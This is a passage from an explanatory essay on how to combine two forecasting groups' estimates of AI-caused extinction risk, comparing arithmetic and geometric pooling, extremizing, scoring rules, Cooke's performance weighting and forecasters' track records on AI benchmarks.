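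A further problem is that extremizing may push in the wrong direction. Dietrich and List propose multiplying probabilities when people have separate evidence, with a correction for the starting point they shared before they gathered it. For two people and a yes-or-no question, their rule comes to

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

where o₀ is the odds at that shared starting point. If both groups started from 50%, then o₀ is 1 and the rule gives 0.012%, the same as extremizing with a power of 2. But few people start by thinking that human extinction is as likely as not. If both groups started from 1%, the rule gives about 1.2%. If they started from 0.1%, both have found evidence of danger, and the rule gives 10.5%, well above either estimate. Nobody knows what starting point the groups shared, if they shared one at all. Ordinary extremizing in effect assumes 50%, which is reasonable for a close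 election but very hard to justify here.

Separate evidence doesn't always favour multiplication or geometric pooling. Suppose each group's figure were a frequency, 38 cases in 10,000 for the superforecasters and 300 in a different 10,000 for the experts. Merging the samples would give 338 in 20,000, or 1.69%, which is the arithmetic pool. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that arithmetic pooling also approximates the result of merging samples of coin tosses when the samples are large and equal in size. They also show that if one person saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and another saw 30 in a different 100, geometrically pooling their views about the coin's bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100, when the full evidence is 100 heads in 200. The pool gets the proportion of heads right but understates how much evidence there is. These examples don't identify the right formula for AI extinction,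 where neither group has a sample, but they show that it depends on where the forecasters' opinions came from.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose something happens that both groups consider ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each group should then multiply its odds of extinction by ten, which raises the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 3.7% and the experts' from 3% to 23.6%. An official could pool these new estimates or multiply the odds from last year's pooled figure by ten.

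Geometric pooling gives 9.8% whether policymakers pool the groups' updated estimates or update last year's pooled estimate. With arithmetic pooling, the first method gives 13.6% and the second gives 14.7%.

The property that geometric pooling has here is external Bayesianity. Albert Madansky introduced the idea in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, as a requirement that the group should look to an outsider like one person who updates by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence). In symbols, where F is the pooling formula and P(X | E) is the probability of X after learning E:

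F(P₁(· | E), …, Pₙ(· | E))(X) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(X | E)

Madansky proved that an arithmetic pool has this property in general only if one person has all the weight. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) shows that, under certain technical conditions, the geometric pool is the only formula that has it. Dietrich and List are less impressed by this uniqueness because they don't find those conditions compelling in themselves, and without them some variants of the geometric pool also have the property.

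The practical argument for the property is that, without it, someone who controls when evidence comes out can influence the group's figure. In the example above, the timing changes that figure by one percentage point.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the property is always desirable. They describe two equally expert racegoers, one who thought a horse had very probably won yesterday and one who thought it very probably had not. When both learn that the horse won, the one who expected it deserves more weight in forecasting today's race. An arithmetic pool can allow for this by making each person's new weight proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence, and the two routes then agree again. In the AI example, the experts would have given the evidence a slightly higher probability, so their weight would rise from 50% to 55%, and the arithmetic pool of the updated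 estimates would be 14.7%. The discrepancy of one percentage point appears only if officials keep the weights fixed.

### Splitting the question

Arithmetic pooling has the advantage of giving the same total when a question is divided into parts. In the tournament, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.03% risk of AI extinction by 2050 and another 0.35% between 2050 and 2100. The experts' medians imply 1.1% and 1.9%. Pooling each period arithmetically gives 0.565% and 1.125%, which add up to 1.69%, as before.

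With geometric pooling, the total risk depends on whether the question is split into parts. Pooling over three outcomes (extinction by 2050, extinction later and no extinction) gives a total risk of 1.00% by 2100, compared with 1.07% when the question isn't split. The difference would be larger if the groups disagreed more about the parts. For example, if the superforecasters divided their 0.38% into 0.30% from AI acting against human wishes and 0.08% from people misusing AI, while the experts divided their 3% into 0.5% and 2.5%, the geometric pool would be 0.84%, although neither group had changed its overall estimate.

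In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people agree that the chance of no rain is 50%, but one thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and the other thinks it is half as likely. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives about a 51.5% chance of no rain, even though both people put it at 50%.

The property that protects the arithmetic pool is marginalization. Pooling people's complete opinions and then reading off one event gives the same answer as pooling their opinions about that event alone. The statistician Kevin McConway proved that it amounts to requiring the pooled probability of an event X to depend only on the individual probabilities of X:

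F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(X) = G(X, P₁(X), …, Pₙ(X))

for some function G. Dietrich and List point out that this prevents manipulation by whoever sets the agenda. An official who wanted a lower figure for AI extinction could not get one by asking for a breakdown by cause.

But marginalization also forces the pooler to ignore useful clues. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives an example in which a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor's answer to the second question may show that their answer to the first deserves no weight, but a formula with marginalization and fixed weights cannot use that information. Similarly, an official might reasonably trust an AI forecast less if the forecaster's other answers were absurd.

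### Events that neither group connects

Suppose both groups think AI extinction has nothing to do with whether a large volcano erupts this century. The superforecasters put the chance of an eruption at 10% and the experts put it at 30% (both figures are invented). The superforecasters would then put the chance of both events at 0.038%, and the experts would put it at 0.9%.

Arithmetic pooling gives 1.69% for AI extinction, 20% for an eruption and 0.469% for both. If the events were independent in the pooled estimate, the probability of both would be 20% of 1.69%, or 0.338%. The pool therefore implies that an eruption would raise the risk of AI extinction to 2.35%, though neither group believes the two are connected. This happens because an eruption would be evidence in favour of the experts, who gave both events higher probabilities.

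Preservation of independence requires that if every person's probabilities satisfy P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y), the pooled probabilities do too. Geometric pooling meets this requirement in this example if one pools the four combinations of events, but it can fail when someone divides the outcomes more finely. Dietrich and List report that every arithmetic and geometric pool fails in some cases unless one person has all the weight.

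Elkin and Pettigrew take the failure seriously because a group that acted on such probabilities could accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money. Dietrich and List think the requirement is too strong. They think a pool should preserve independence that reflects how the world works, such as the lack of any causal link between volcanoes and software, but need not preserve independence that is only a numerical coincidence.

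### Why no formula has every property

When there are more than two possible outcomes, no formula can satisfy both marginalization and external Bayesianity while also preserving unanimous opinions and giving weight to more than one person. This is because arithmetic pools are the only formulas that satisfy marginalization and preserve unanimous opinions, and they lack external Bayesianity unless one person has all the weight.

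The question of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 has only two outcomes, so the geometric pool has all four of these properties. But a government compiling a risk register usually wants consistent figures for several dates, causes or levels of harm. That involves more than two outcomes, and the geometric pool then no longer has all four properties.

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dennis Lindley objected to judging pools by these tests, as did Genest and Zidek, who reviewed the many proposed formulas in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). They argued that a pooled probability isn't any single person's belief and needn't behave like one. That is a fair reply if the pool only summarises a disagreement, but it is less convincing if a ministry adopts the pooled figure as its own and updates it every year, because the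 ministry then has to act on it as a person would.

Dietrich and List also think the choice should depend on the purpose of pooling. In their view, arithmetic pooling can be a fair procedure for representing everyone's opinion, but geometric pooling is better justified for reflecting the evidence when everyone has the same information.

### What scoring rules have to do with it

Neyman and Roughgarden connect each pool to a way of paying forecasters. A proper scoring rule, the kind that rewards honesty, can take many forms, and the best known are the quadratic and the logarithmic. If a forecaster gives the probability p to an event, the score is:

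| Rule | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2p − p² − (1 − p)² | 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² |
| Logarithmic | ln p | ln (1 − p) |

A forecaster's stake in an event is their score if it happens minus their score if it doesn't. This is 4p − 2 under the quadratic rule, where p is the forecaster's probability for the event, and the log odds under the logarithmic rule. Neyman and Roughgarden find the probability for which the stake equals the weighted average of the individual forecasters' stakes. This gives the arithmetic pool under the quadratic rule and the geometric pool under the logarithmic rule.

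They prove that this choice guarantees a better score than an official would get, on average, by tossing a coin to decide which group's estimate to adopt. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 1.69% beats that average by 0.00034 whether or not extinction happens. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 1.07% beats it by 0.0063 in either case. No other report guarantees as large an improvement under the same rule.

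The quadratic and logarithmic scoring rules differ most in how they treat small probabilities. If AI did cause extinction, a forecast of 0.38% would score 0.10 less than a forecast of 3% under the quadratic rule, where scores run from −1 to 1. Under the logarithmic rule it would score 2.07 less, and there is no limit to how low a score can go. Choosing a pool is therefore partly a judgement about how different two small probabilities are. The arithmetic pool suits someone who thinks in percentage points and so sees 0.1% and 1% as close together. The geometric pool suits someone who thinks that going from 0.1% to 1% is as big a step as going from 1% to about 9%.

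## Which average should a policy decision use?

Arithmetic pooling of 0.38% and 3% gives 1.69%, and geometric pooling gives 1.07%. People who favour geometric pooling mostly cite its accuracy on questions with known answers, while those who favour arithmetic pooling are more concerned with the consequences of basing a decision on the result.

### The insider's low estimate

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommends the geometric pool as the default. One of Sevilla's arguments has two premises:

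1. If a well-informed person gives an event a very low probability, the pooled estimate should depend on how low it is.
2. The arithmetic pool barely depends on it, and the geometric pool does.

Suppose an outsider puts the chance of some event at 10% and an insider puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about 5%, while the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, is 1.04%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.33%.

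The second premise is a matter of arithmetic, so the dispute is about how far the first applies. Alex Mennen, who argued the opposite in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objects that Sevilla's example assumes the lower estimate is better informed. An official who knows that should give the insider more weight under either formula. This only partly answers Sevilla, because even with 90% of the weight on the insider, the weighted arithmetic average is 1.09%, and nearly all of that comes from the outsider's estimate.

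Mennen also points out that the lower estimate may be the one based on less knowledge. Suppose two people forecast the exact sequence of 20 coin tosses. One gives every sequence the same chance, about 1 in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second person is claiming special knowledge about the coin, while the first has given the answer anyone would give without it.

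AI extinction may be more like the coin sequence than like Sevilla's example. Someone who has never studied AI could reach a low estimate simply because humanity has survived so far. The experts' 3% could then reflect either extra knowledge or extra error. If either group in the tournament counts as insiders, it is the AI experts, who gave the higher estimate.

One of Mennen's readers replied with a simulation in which geometric pooling did better across a wide range of settings. Several experts observe the same changing probability, each at a random moment, and nobody knows who looked last. The probability starts at 50%, so estimates far from 50% tend to come from people who looked later and know more. Geometric pooling gives those estimates more influence. But if the probability had started near zero, a very low estimate would be much weaker evidence that the expert knew more.

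### Which pool has been more accurate?

The best-known evidence for geometric pooling comes from Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), who combined 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric pool beat both the arithmetic pool and the median, and extremizing improved it further. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) both cite the study in favour of geometric pooling.

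Another forecaster then compared the methods on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

| Method | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log loss, equal weights | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted more |
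|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |

The geometric pool performed best in every column, but the weights mattered more than the choice of pool. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the arithmetic pool's Brier score by 0.016, while switching from the arithmetic to the geometric pool improved the score by only 0.008.

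Mennen suspects that the geometric pool scored better because the forecasters were underconfident. Geometric pooling usually gives a result further from 50% than arithmetic pooling does, which would correct for this. Later data fit this explanation fairly well. On the most recent 330 questions, when Metaculus forecasters were better calibrated, the gap between the two pools' recency-weighted Brier scores shrank from 0.006 to 0.004. When Sevilla extremized each pool by the amount that worked best for it, their Brier scores became identical, and the geometric pool scored better only on log loss. The geometric pool may therefore have a real advantage when forecasts are extreme, but much of its lead on ordinary questions seems to come from correcting underconfidence.

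Nobody knows whether forecasters are underconfident about AI extinction risk. If they are overconfident, the arithmetic pool could be the better choice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that arithmetic pooling can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasts but can worsen the calibration of well-calibrated ones.

More recent tests with AI forecasters don't settle which average is better. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the arithmetic mean of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140 and the median had 0.1138. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the preference for averaging log odds as "empirical, not formal", and attributes part of the benefit to failed runs, which the software records as forecasts of 50%. These distort an average of log odds less than an average of probabilities.

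*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. The study used past questions to learn each forecaster's weight in a form of arithmetic pooling. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters together matched or beat the group's best forecaster. The learned weights were important to this result, but governments have no past human extinctions from which to learn them.

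These studies also provide little evidence about probabilities as low as 1%. The Metaculus comparison used only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it could not have included the superforecasters' 0.38%. In an older experiment with trivia questions, where estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, the two pools performed about equally well.

An analyst would struggle to distinguish 1.69% from 1.07% even with a large collection of rare events. If one of those figures were the true chance on every question, the analyst would need the outcomes of roughly 4,500 to 7,000 independent questions before the difference in Brier scores was twice its standard error. Counting how often each pool lands on the correct side of 50% would not help, because the arithmetic and geometric pools of two equally weighted estimates always fall on the same side, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has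 its world*. Governments would also want to act on extinction risks far below 50%.

### When the number feeds a decision

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Sevilla with an example of a choice between two options. One is certain to be worth 10. The other is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and one expert puts its chance of success at 10% and another at 0.1%.

The arithmetic pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25 on average, more than the certain option. The geometric pool is about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5, so the certain option is better. Ord thinks the arithmetic pool gives the more sensible answer. If the pessimist's estimate falls to one in a billion, the geometric pool makes the gamble a bad choice even with a prize of 500,000, although the other expert still gives it a one-in-ten chance of success.

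A reader of Mennen's post offered a counterexample. Nine people correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic pool is about 1 in 100, which would make tickets look like a very good investment. The geometric pool is about 1 in 20 million.

But someone else gave an example where the same estimates should lead to a different conclusion. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them make a rough calculation from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that every known Covid variant contains it, and says 1 in 10. An official who saw only the ten numbers couldn't tell this case from the lottery example.

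Ord doesn't think the arithmetic pool is always right for decisions either. Suppose two experts put the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic pool implies it will last about 20 years on average, and the geometric pool implies about 100. Ord prefers to calculate the expected lifespan under each estimate, which gives 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those to get 505 years.

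The same procedure works for AI extinction. The average of the superforecasters' 30 million expected deaths and the experts' 240 million is 135 million. The average probability, 1.69%, gives the same figure because expected deaths are proportional to probability. The geometric pool would give 86 million.

### Treating each group as a hypothesis

The arithmetic pool also follows from an ordinary rule of probability, if one accepts two premises:

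1. Either the superforecasters' estimate is right or the experts' is, but the official doesn't know which.
2. The official can give each possibility a probability.

By the law of total probability, the chance of extinction is then

P(extinction) = P(superforecasters right) × 0.38% + P(experts right) × 3%

With equal chances, this comes to 1.69%. The weights now have a clear meaning, since each is the probability that a group is right.

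Tammet and colleagues give the everyday example of a question about "Cambridge" that doesn't specify whether it means the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The probability that the answer is yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other. If the two meanings are equally likely, the overall probability of yes is 55%, which is the arithmetic pool. The geometric pool is 57%.

The first premise is much harder to accept for AI extinction, because both groups could be wrong. Suppose an official sees a 40% chance that each group is right and a 20% chance that both are wrong and the true risk is 10%. The total is then 3.35%, which is higher than either group's estimate. If the official instead assumes that extinction is impossible when both groups are wrong, the total is 1.35%. The law of total probability still holds, but the answer depends heavily on the risk assumed in that case, which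 neither median represents.

Another difficulty is that the groups had already heard each other's arguments. If superforecasters thought there was a 10% chance that the experts' 3% was right, that alone would add 0.3 percentage points to their estimate. Their median of 0.38% therefore implies that they gave the experts at most a 13% chance of being right. An official who gives the experts a 50% chance is overruling the superforecasters' judgement of the experts' case, which may be reasonable but needs a justification.

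Sevilla accepts arithmetic pooling for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions but prefers geometric pooling for people who have already weighed everything they know. The tournament's forecasters fall between these two cases. They had months to consider other views, but the 2023 follow-up suggests that skeptics and concerned participants still reasoned from different ideas about how the world changes.

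### Matching the pool to the disagreement

The right way to combine 0.38% and 3% depends on why the groups disagree.

| Reason for the disagreement | Suitable rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, each equally likely to be right | Arithmetic pool | 1.69% |
| Different readings of the same evidence | Geometric pool | 1.07% |
| Separate evidence, after both groups started from 1% | Multiply the odds and correct for the starting point | 1.2% |
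| Separate evidence, after both groups started from 0.1% | Multiply the odds and correct for the starting point | 10.5% |

An example from Ord shows how much separate evidence can matter. A dealer deals a jack, a queen and a king to Ann, Ben and Carl, one card each, and the highest card wins. Ann and Ben each look only at their own card, and each says that Carl has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because whoever held it would have put Carl's chance at zero. So Carl has the king and is certain to win, although every average of the two estimates is 50%.

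After months of debate, the groups in the tournament shared most of their evidence, so multiplying their odds would count much of it twice. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who each toss a coin once, multiply their probabilities for how biased it is, then toss and multiply again. Together they have seen one head in four tosses, but they end up with the opinions they would have after two heads in six. Geometric pooling avoids this double counting.

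Geometric pooling is a sensible compromise if the groups read the same evidence differently, but it isn't a way to find the true probability. Tammet and colleagues show that it does give the correct probability when both people start from 50%, have independent evidence, and report log odds twice as large as that evidence justifies. In the running example, the superforecasters' evidence would then support a risk of about 6%, and the experts' about 15%. Few people in either group would accept that description of their reasoning.

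The table's first row seems the closest match for a policy decision. Superforecasters and domain experts broadly agree about when powerful AI will arrive but disagree about what it will do, so they seem to differ more in their models than in their information. This is a judgement, though, and someone who thinks the groups mostly interpret the same facts differently could reasonably choose the geometric pool.

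### How an average "dissolved" AI risk

The choice between pools had a much larger effect in "Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The essay concerned AI takeover, in which an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. That can happen without extinction, so the essay's figures aren't comparable with those in the running example.

The essay divided the path to disaster into six steps, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. One step is that it is hard to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Forty-two people, recruited from online communities interested in AI risk, estimated the probability of each step. The essay then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times to show how widely the total risk might vary.

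The geometric pool of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, which became the headline result, and the arithmetic pool was 9.7%. The Future Fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans substantially. The geometric pool was below 3%, and the arithmetic pool was more than three times that.

Critics pointed out that the essay's headline figure of 1.6% contradicted its own results, if those results were treated as possible values of the true risk. The results included a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeded 35%, which alone adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability.

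One critic used two coins to illustrate the mistake of basing a decision on the geometric pool. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 98% or 2% of the time, with equal probability. A bet pays $80 if both land heads and costs $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 49% or 1%, which averages to 25%, so the bet makes $5 on average. The geometric pool of 49% and 1% is about 9%, and anyone who used that figure would expect to lose $11 on average and turn the bet down.

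The critics also objected to combining different people's answers at random. Someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the others too, and drawing each step separately ignores that connection. When the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the geometric pool was 2.3% and the arithmetic pool was 17.3%. Keeping each person's answers together therefore mattered, but much less than the choice of pool, which changed the result about sixfold in the original analysis and more than sevenfold in this one.

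Very low answers had a large effect on the headline figure. When the author removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, the geometric pool rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The author conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer the geometric pool here, and said the essay's main point was the spread of the results. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while a few were extremely high. Knowing this spread is useful if cheap research could show whether the true risk is low or high, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right number for an expected-loss calculation.

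### What this implies for 0.38% and 3%

A government that wants to multiply the probability of AI extinction by the harm it would cause should use the arithmetic pool, weighting each group by how likely it thinks that group is to be right. Equal weights give 1.69%. The geometric pool gives 1.07%, which is a reasonable summary of what the two groups believe. Geometric pooling might also prove more accurate than arithmetic pooling if someone could score both on thousands of similar questions.

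Using 1.07% in the cost calculation has the same effect as using a weighted arithmetic average with about 26% of the weight on the experts and 74% on the superforecasters. An official might have good reasons for trusting the superforecasters that much more, but should state them rather than let the weights follow from the choice of formula.

This recommendation is to pool the two groups' medians. Applying the arithmetic pool to individual answers would give a few people enormous influence. The highest estimate in the tournament, about 92%, would add more than half a percentage point to the average of all 163 participants in Grilo's analysis, which is more than the superforecasters' median. Taking each group's median first avoids this.

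For the medians, the choice of weights affects the pooled estimate more than the choice of formula does. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic pool multiplies the estimate by about 1.6, while raising the experts' share of the arithmetic pool from 25% to 75% multiplies it by about 2.3.

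## Can track records set the weights?

Officials need a reason to give one group more weight than the other, and the obvious one is past accuracy. Weighting by track record works well where experts can first answer many questions that closely resemble the one at issue, but no such questions exist for extinction caused by AI. The nearest substitutes support weights fairly close to equal, perhaps with modestly more for the AI experts.

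### Cooke's classical model

The best-developed method is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s. Researchers have since applied it to subjects such as ice sheets and food poisoning. It begins with seed questions, which are used only to test the experts. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains that, ideally, the experts can't know the answers when they respond but the analysts will learn them afterwards. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* adds that seed questions should be closely related to the question of interest.

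Experts answer each seed question with three numbers, typically chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true value should fall in those ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

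The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. It is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit at least this badly through bad luck. With N seed questions, let sᵢ be the share of true values that landed in range i, and pᵢ the share that should have. The analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D.

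Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions each. The numbers of true values that fall in the careful expert's four ranges are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so D is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. The overconfident expert's middle two ranges are too narrow, so the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, D is about 15 and the score is about 0.002.

On calibration alone, an expert could do well with ranges so wide that nobody could use them. The information score therefore rewards concentrated answers, by comparing the expert's distribution with a broad background distribution that the analyst chooses. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, this score moves slowly, and a twofold difference between experts is already very noticeable. The weight is the product of the two scores:

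weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

Analysts choose the cut-off that optimises the result, as *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* describes. Without a cut-off, the careful expert would still get about 230 times the overconfident expert's weight, even if the overconfident expert were twice as informative.

Performance weighting can give almost all the weight to a few people. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes nine participants who estimated the chance that elderly patients with broken hips would die within 30 days. Based on 14 seed questions, two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the pooled risk ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. That is a large shift to base on 14 questions, and it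 would be alarming if those questions had little to do with hip fractures.

### Whether the weights improve forecasts

The evidence for the method is good, at least in the fields where people use it. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 seed questions. Their baseline forecast was an equally weighted combination of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved on the baseline by 46%. Using performance weights instead improved on it by 65%. If those percentages are reductions in error, performance weights removed about a third of the error left by the equally weighted distributions, but most of the total gain came from using the full distributions.

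Differences between experts could also be luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this the random expert hypothesis and tested it in 49 studies. They calculated that rejecting it in all 49 would be a mistake in about ten of them. So in most of the studies, some experts really were better than others.

Weights will look good on the questions used to set them. In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues checked for this by setting the weights with some of each study's seed questions and testing them on the rest. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, an article in *Resources*, presents the results from 62 studies as clearly favourable to performance weights, though it argues for Cooke's side. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, a 2015 article in *Risk Analysis*, questioned whether weighting experts by performance is worthwhile.

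*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) gives another reason to prefer full distributions to single numbers. It finds that experts' single-number forecasts contain so many enormous errors that their average may never converge, however many experts are added. The tournament's estimates of extinction risk are also single numbers, but they are probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, so one huge error can't ruin an arithmetic average in the same way. An official still has no distribution to score for calibration, though, and would need another way to judge whether the 0.38% or the 3% deserves more trust.

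### How the tournament's forecasters did

The short-run questions in the 2022 tournament are the closest thing to seed questions for AI extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

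The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That is more than five times the gap in accuracy between the groups, so on these questions an official would have gained much more from combining forecasts than from finding the best group.

Individual forecasters did not outperform two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The crowd's median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule can score very well in ordinary years because it ignores the possibility of disaster. If accuracy alone set the weights, the no-change rule would deserve a large share, even though it implies no risk of extinction.

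The most relevant result for weighting is that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. Suppose n people give estimates, and their weights add up to 1. Then

weighted average = plain average + n × covariance of weights and estimates

If the more accurate people don't give systematically higher or lower estimates, weighting them by accuracy hardly changes the average. But with only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of each person's score and could hide a real relationship between accuracy and estimates. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

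### Letting the AI results set the weights

An official might reply that only the AI questions should count, because carbon capture has nothing to do with AI extinction. The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on those questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for multiple-choice exam questions and QuALITY for reading long passages) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

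| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so more. Bayes' rule converts this into weights, if the official treats each group as a hypothesis that might be right:

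new odds on the experts = old odds × (experts' probability / superforecasters' probability)

If the four results are treated as independent, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 for the whole set. The experts' forecasts imply about 1 in 500, which is about 65 times higher. If the two groups start with equal weights, updating on that ratio raises the experts' weight to 98.5%. The weighted average of the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction estimate and the experts' 3% then rises from 1.69% to 2.96%. Using only the Olympiad result, the experts' weight is 79% and the average is 2.45%.

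Both figures overstate the case for the experts. The four results aren't independent, because they largely reflect AI improving faster than people expected. A superforecaster who had learned the MATH score would surely have raised the other three forecasts. If the four results together carry as much information as two typical ones, the experts get 89% of the weight and the pooled estimate is 2.71%. If they carry only as much as one, the experts get 74% and the pooled estimate is 2.32%. Using the Olympiad result alone avoids multiplying correlated results, but it means picking the question where the superforecasters did worst relative to the experts.

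The choice of subject also affects which group looks more accurate. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect more from whatever technology they study, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. An official who adopts Cooke's rule about closely related questions can still justify using only the AI results, but should make that choice before seeing which group did better.

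The biggest problem is that the track records cover forecasts of benchmark scores, not of extinction. Later panel surveys suggest that the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk didn't depend on expecting slow progress, so their errors about progress may not discredit it. By 2026 they expected AGI about as soon as the experts did, but their estimate of AI catastrophe had barely changed since 2022.

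Suppose an official sees only a 20% chance that accuracy in forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction. The official would give the experts 98.5% of the weight if it does and 50% if it doesn't, which averages to about 60%. The combined estimate is then 1.94%, a quarter of a percentage point above the equal-weight figure. The 20% is a guess, but the combined estimate stays below 2.4% unless the official puts the chance above about 55%.

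### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Later forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with various groups' forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, was more bullish than most but still forecast a score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score had reached 94% by September.

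A group that was much more worried about AI forecast near-term benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed 421 people's forecasts of AI progress during 2025. Three-quarters of these people had put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, above 10%. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was too high for a coding benchmark (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against 82%).

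They did worse on AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but around 0.6% did.

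In this survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in forecasting the next year as those who expected it later. The survey can't show that worried people forecast better than superforecasters, because the two groups answered different questions and people chose to take part.

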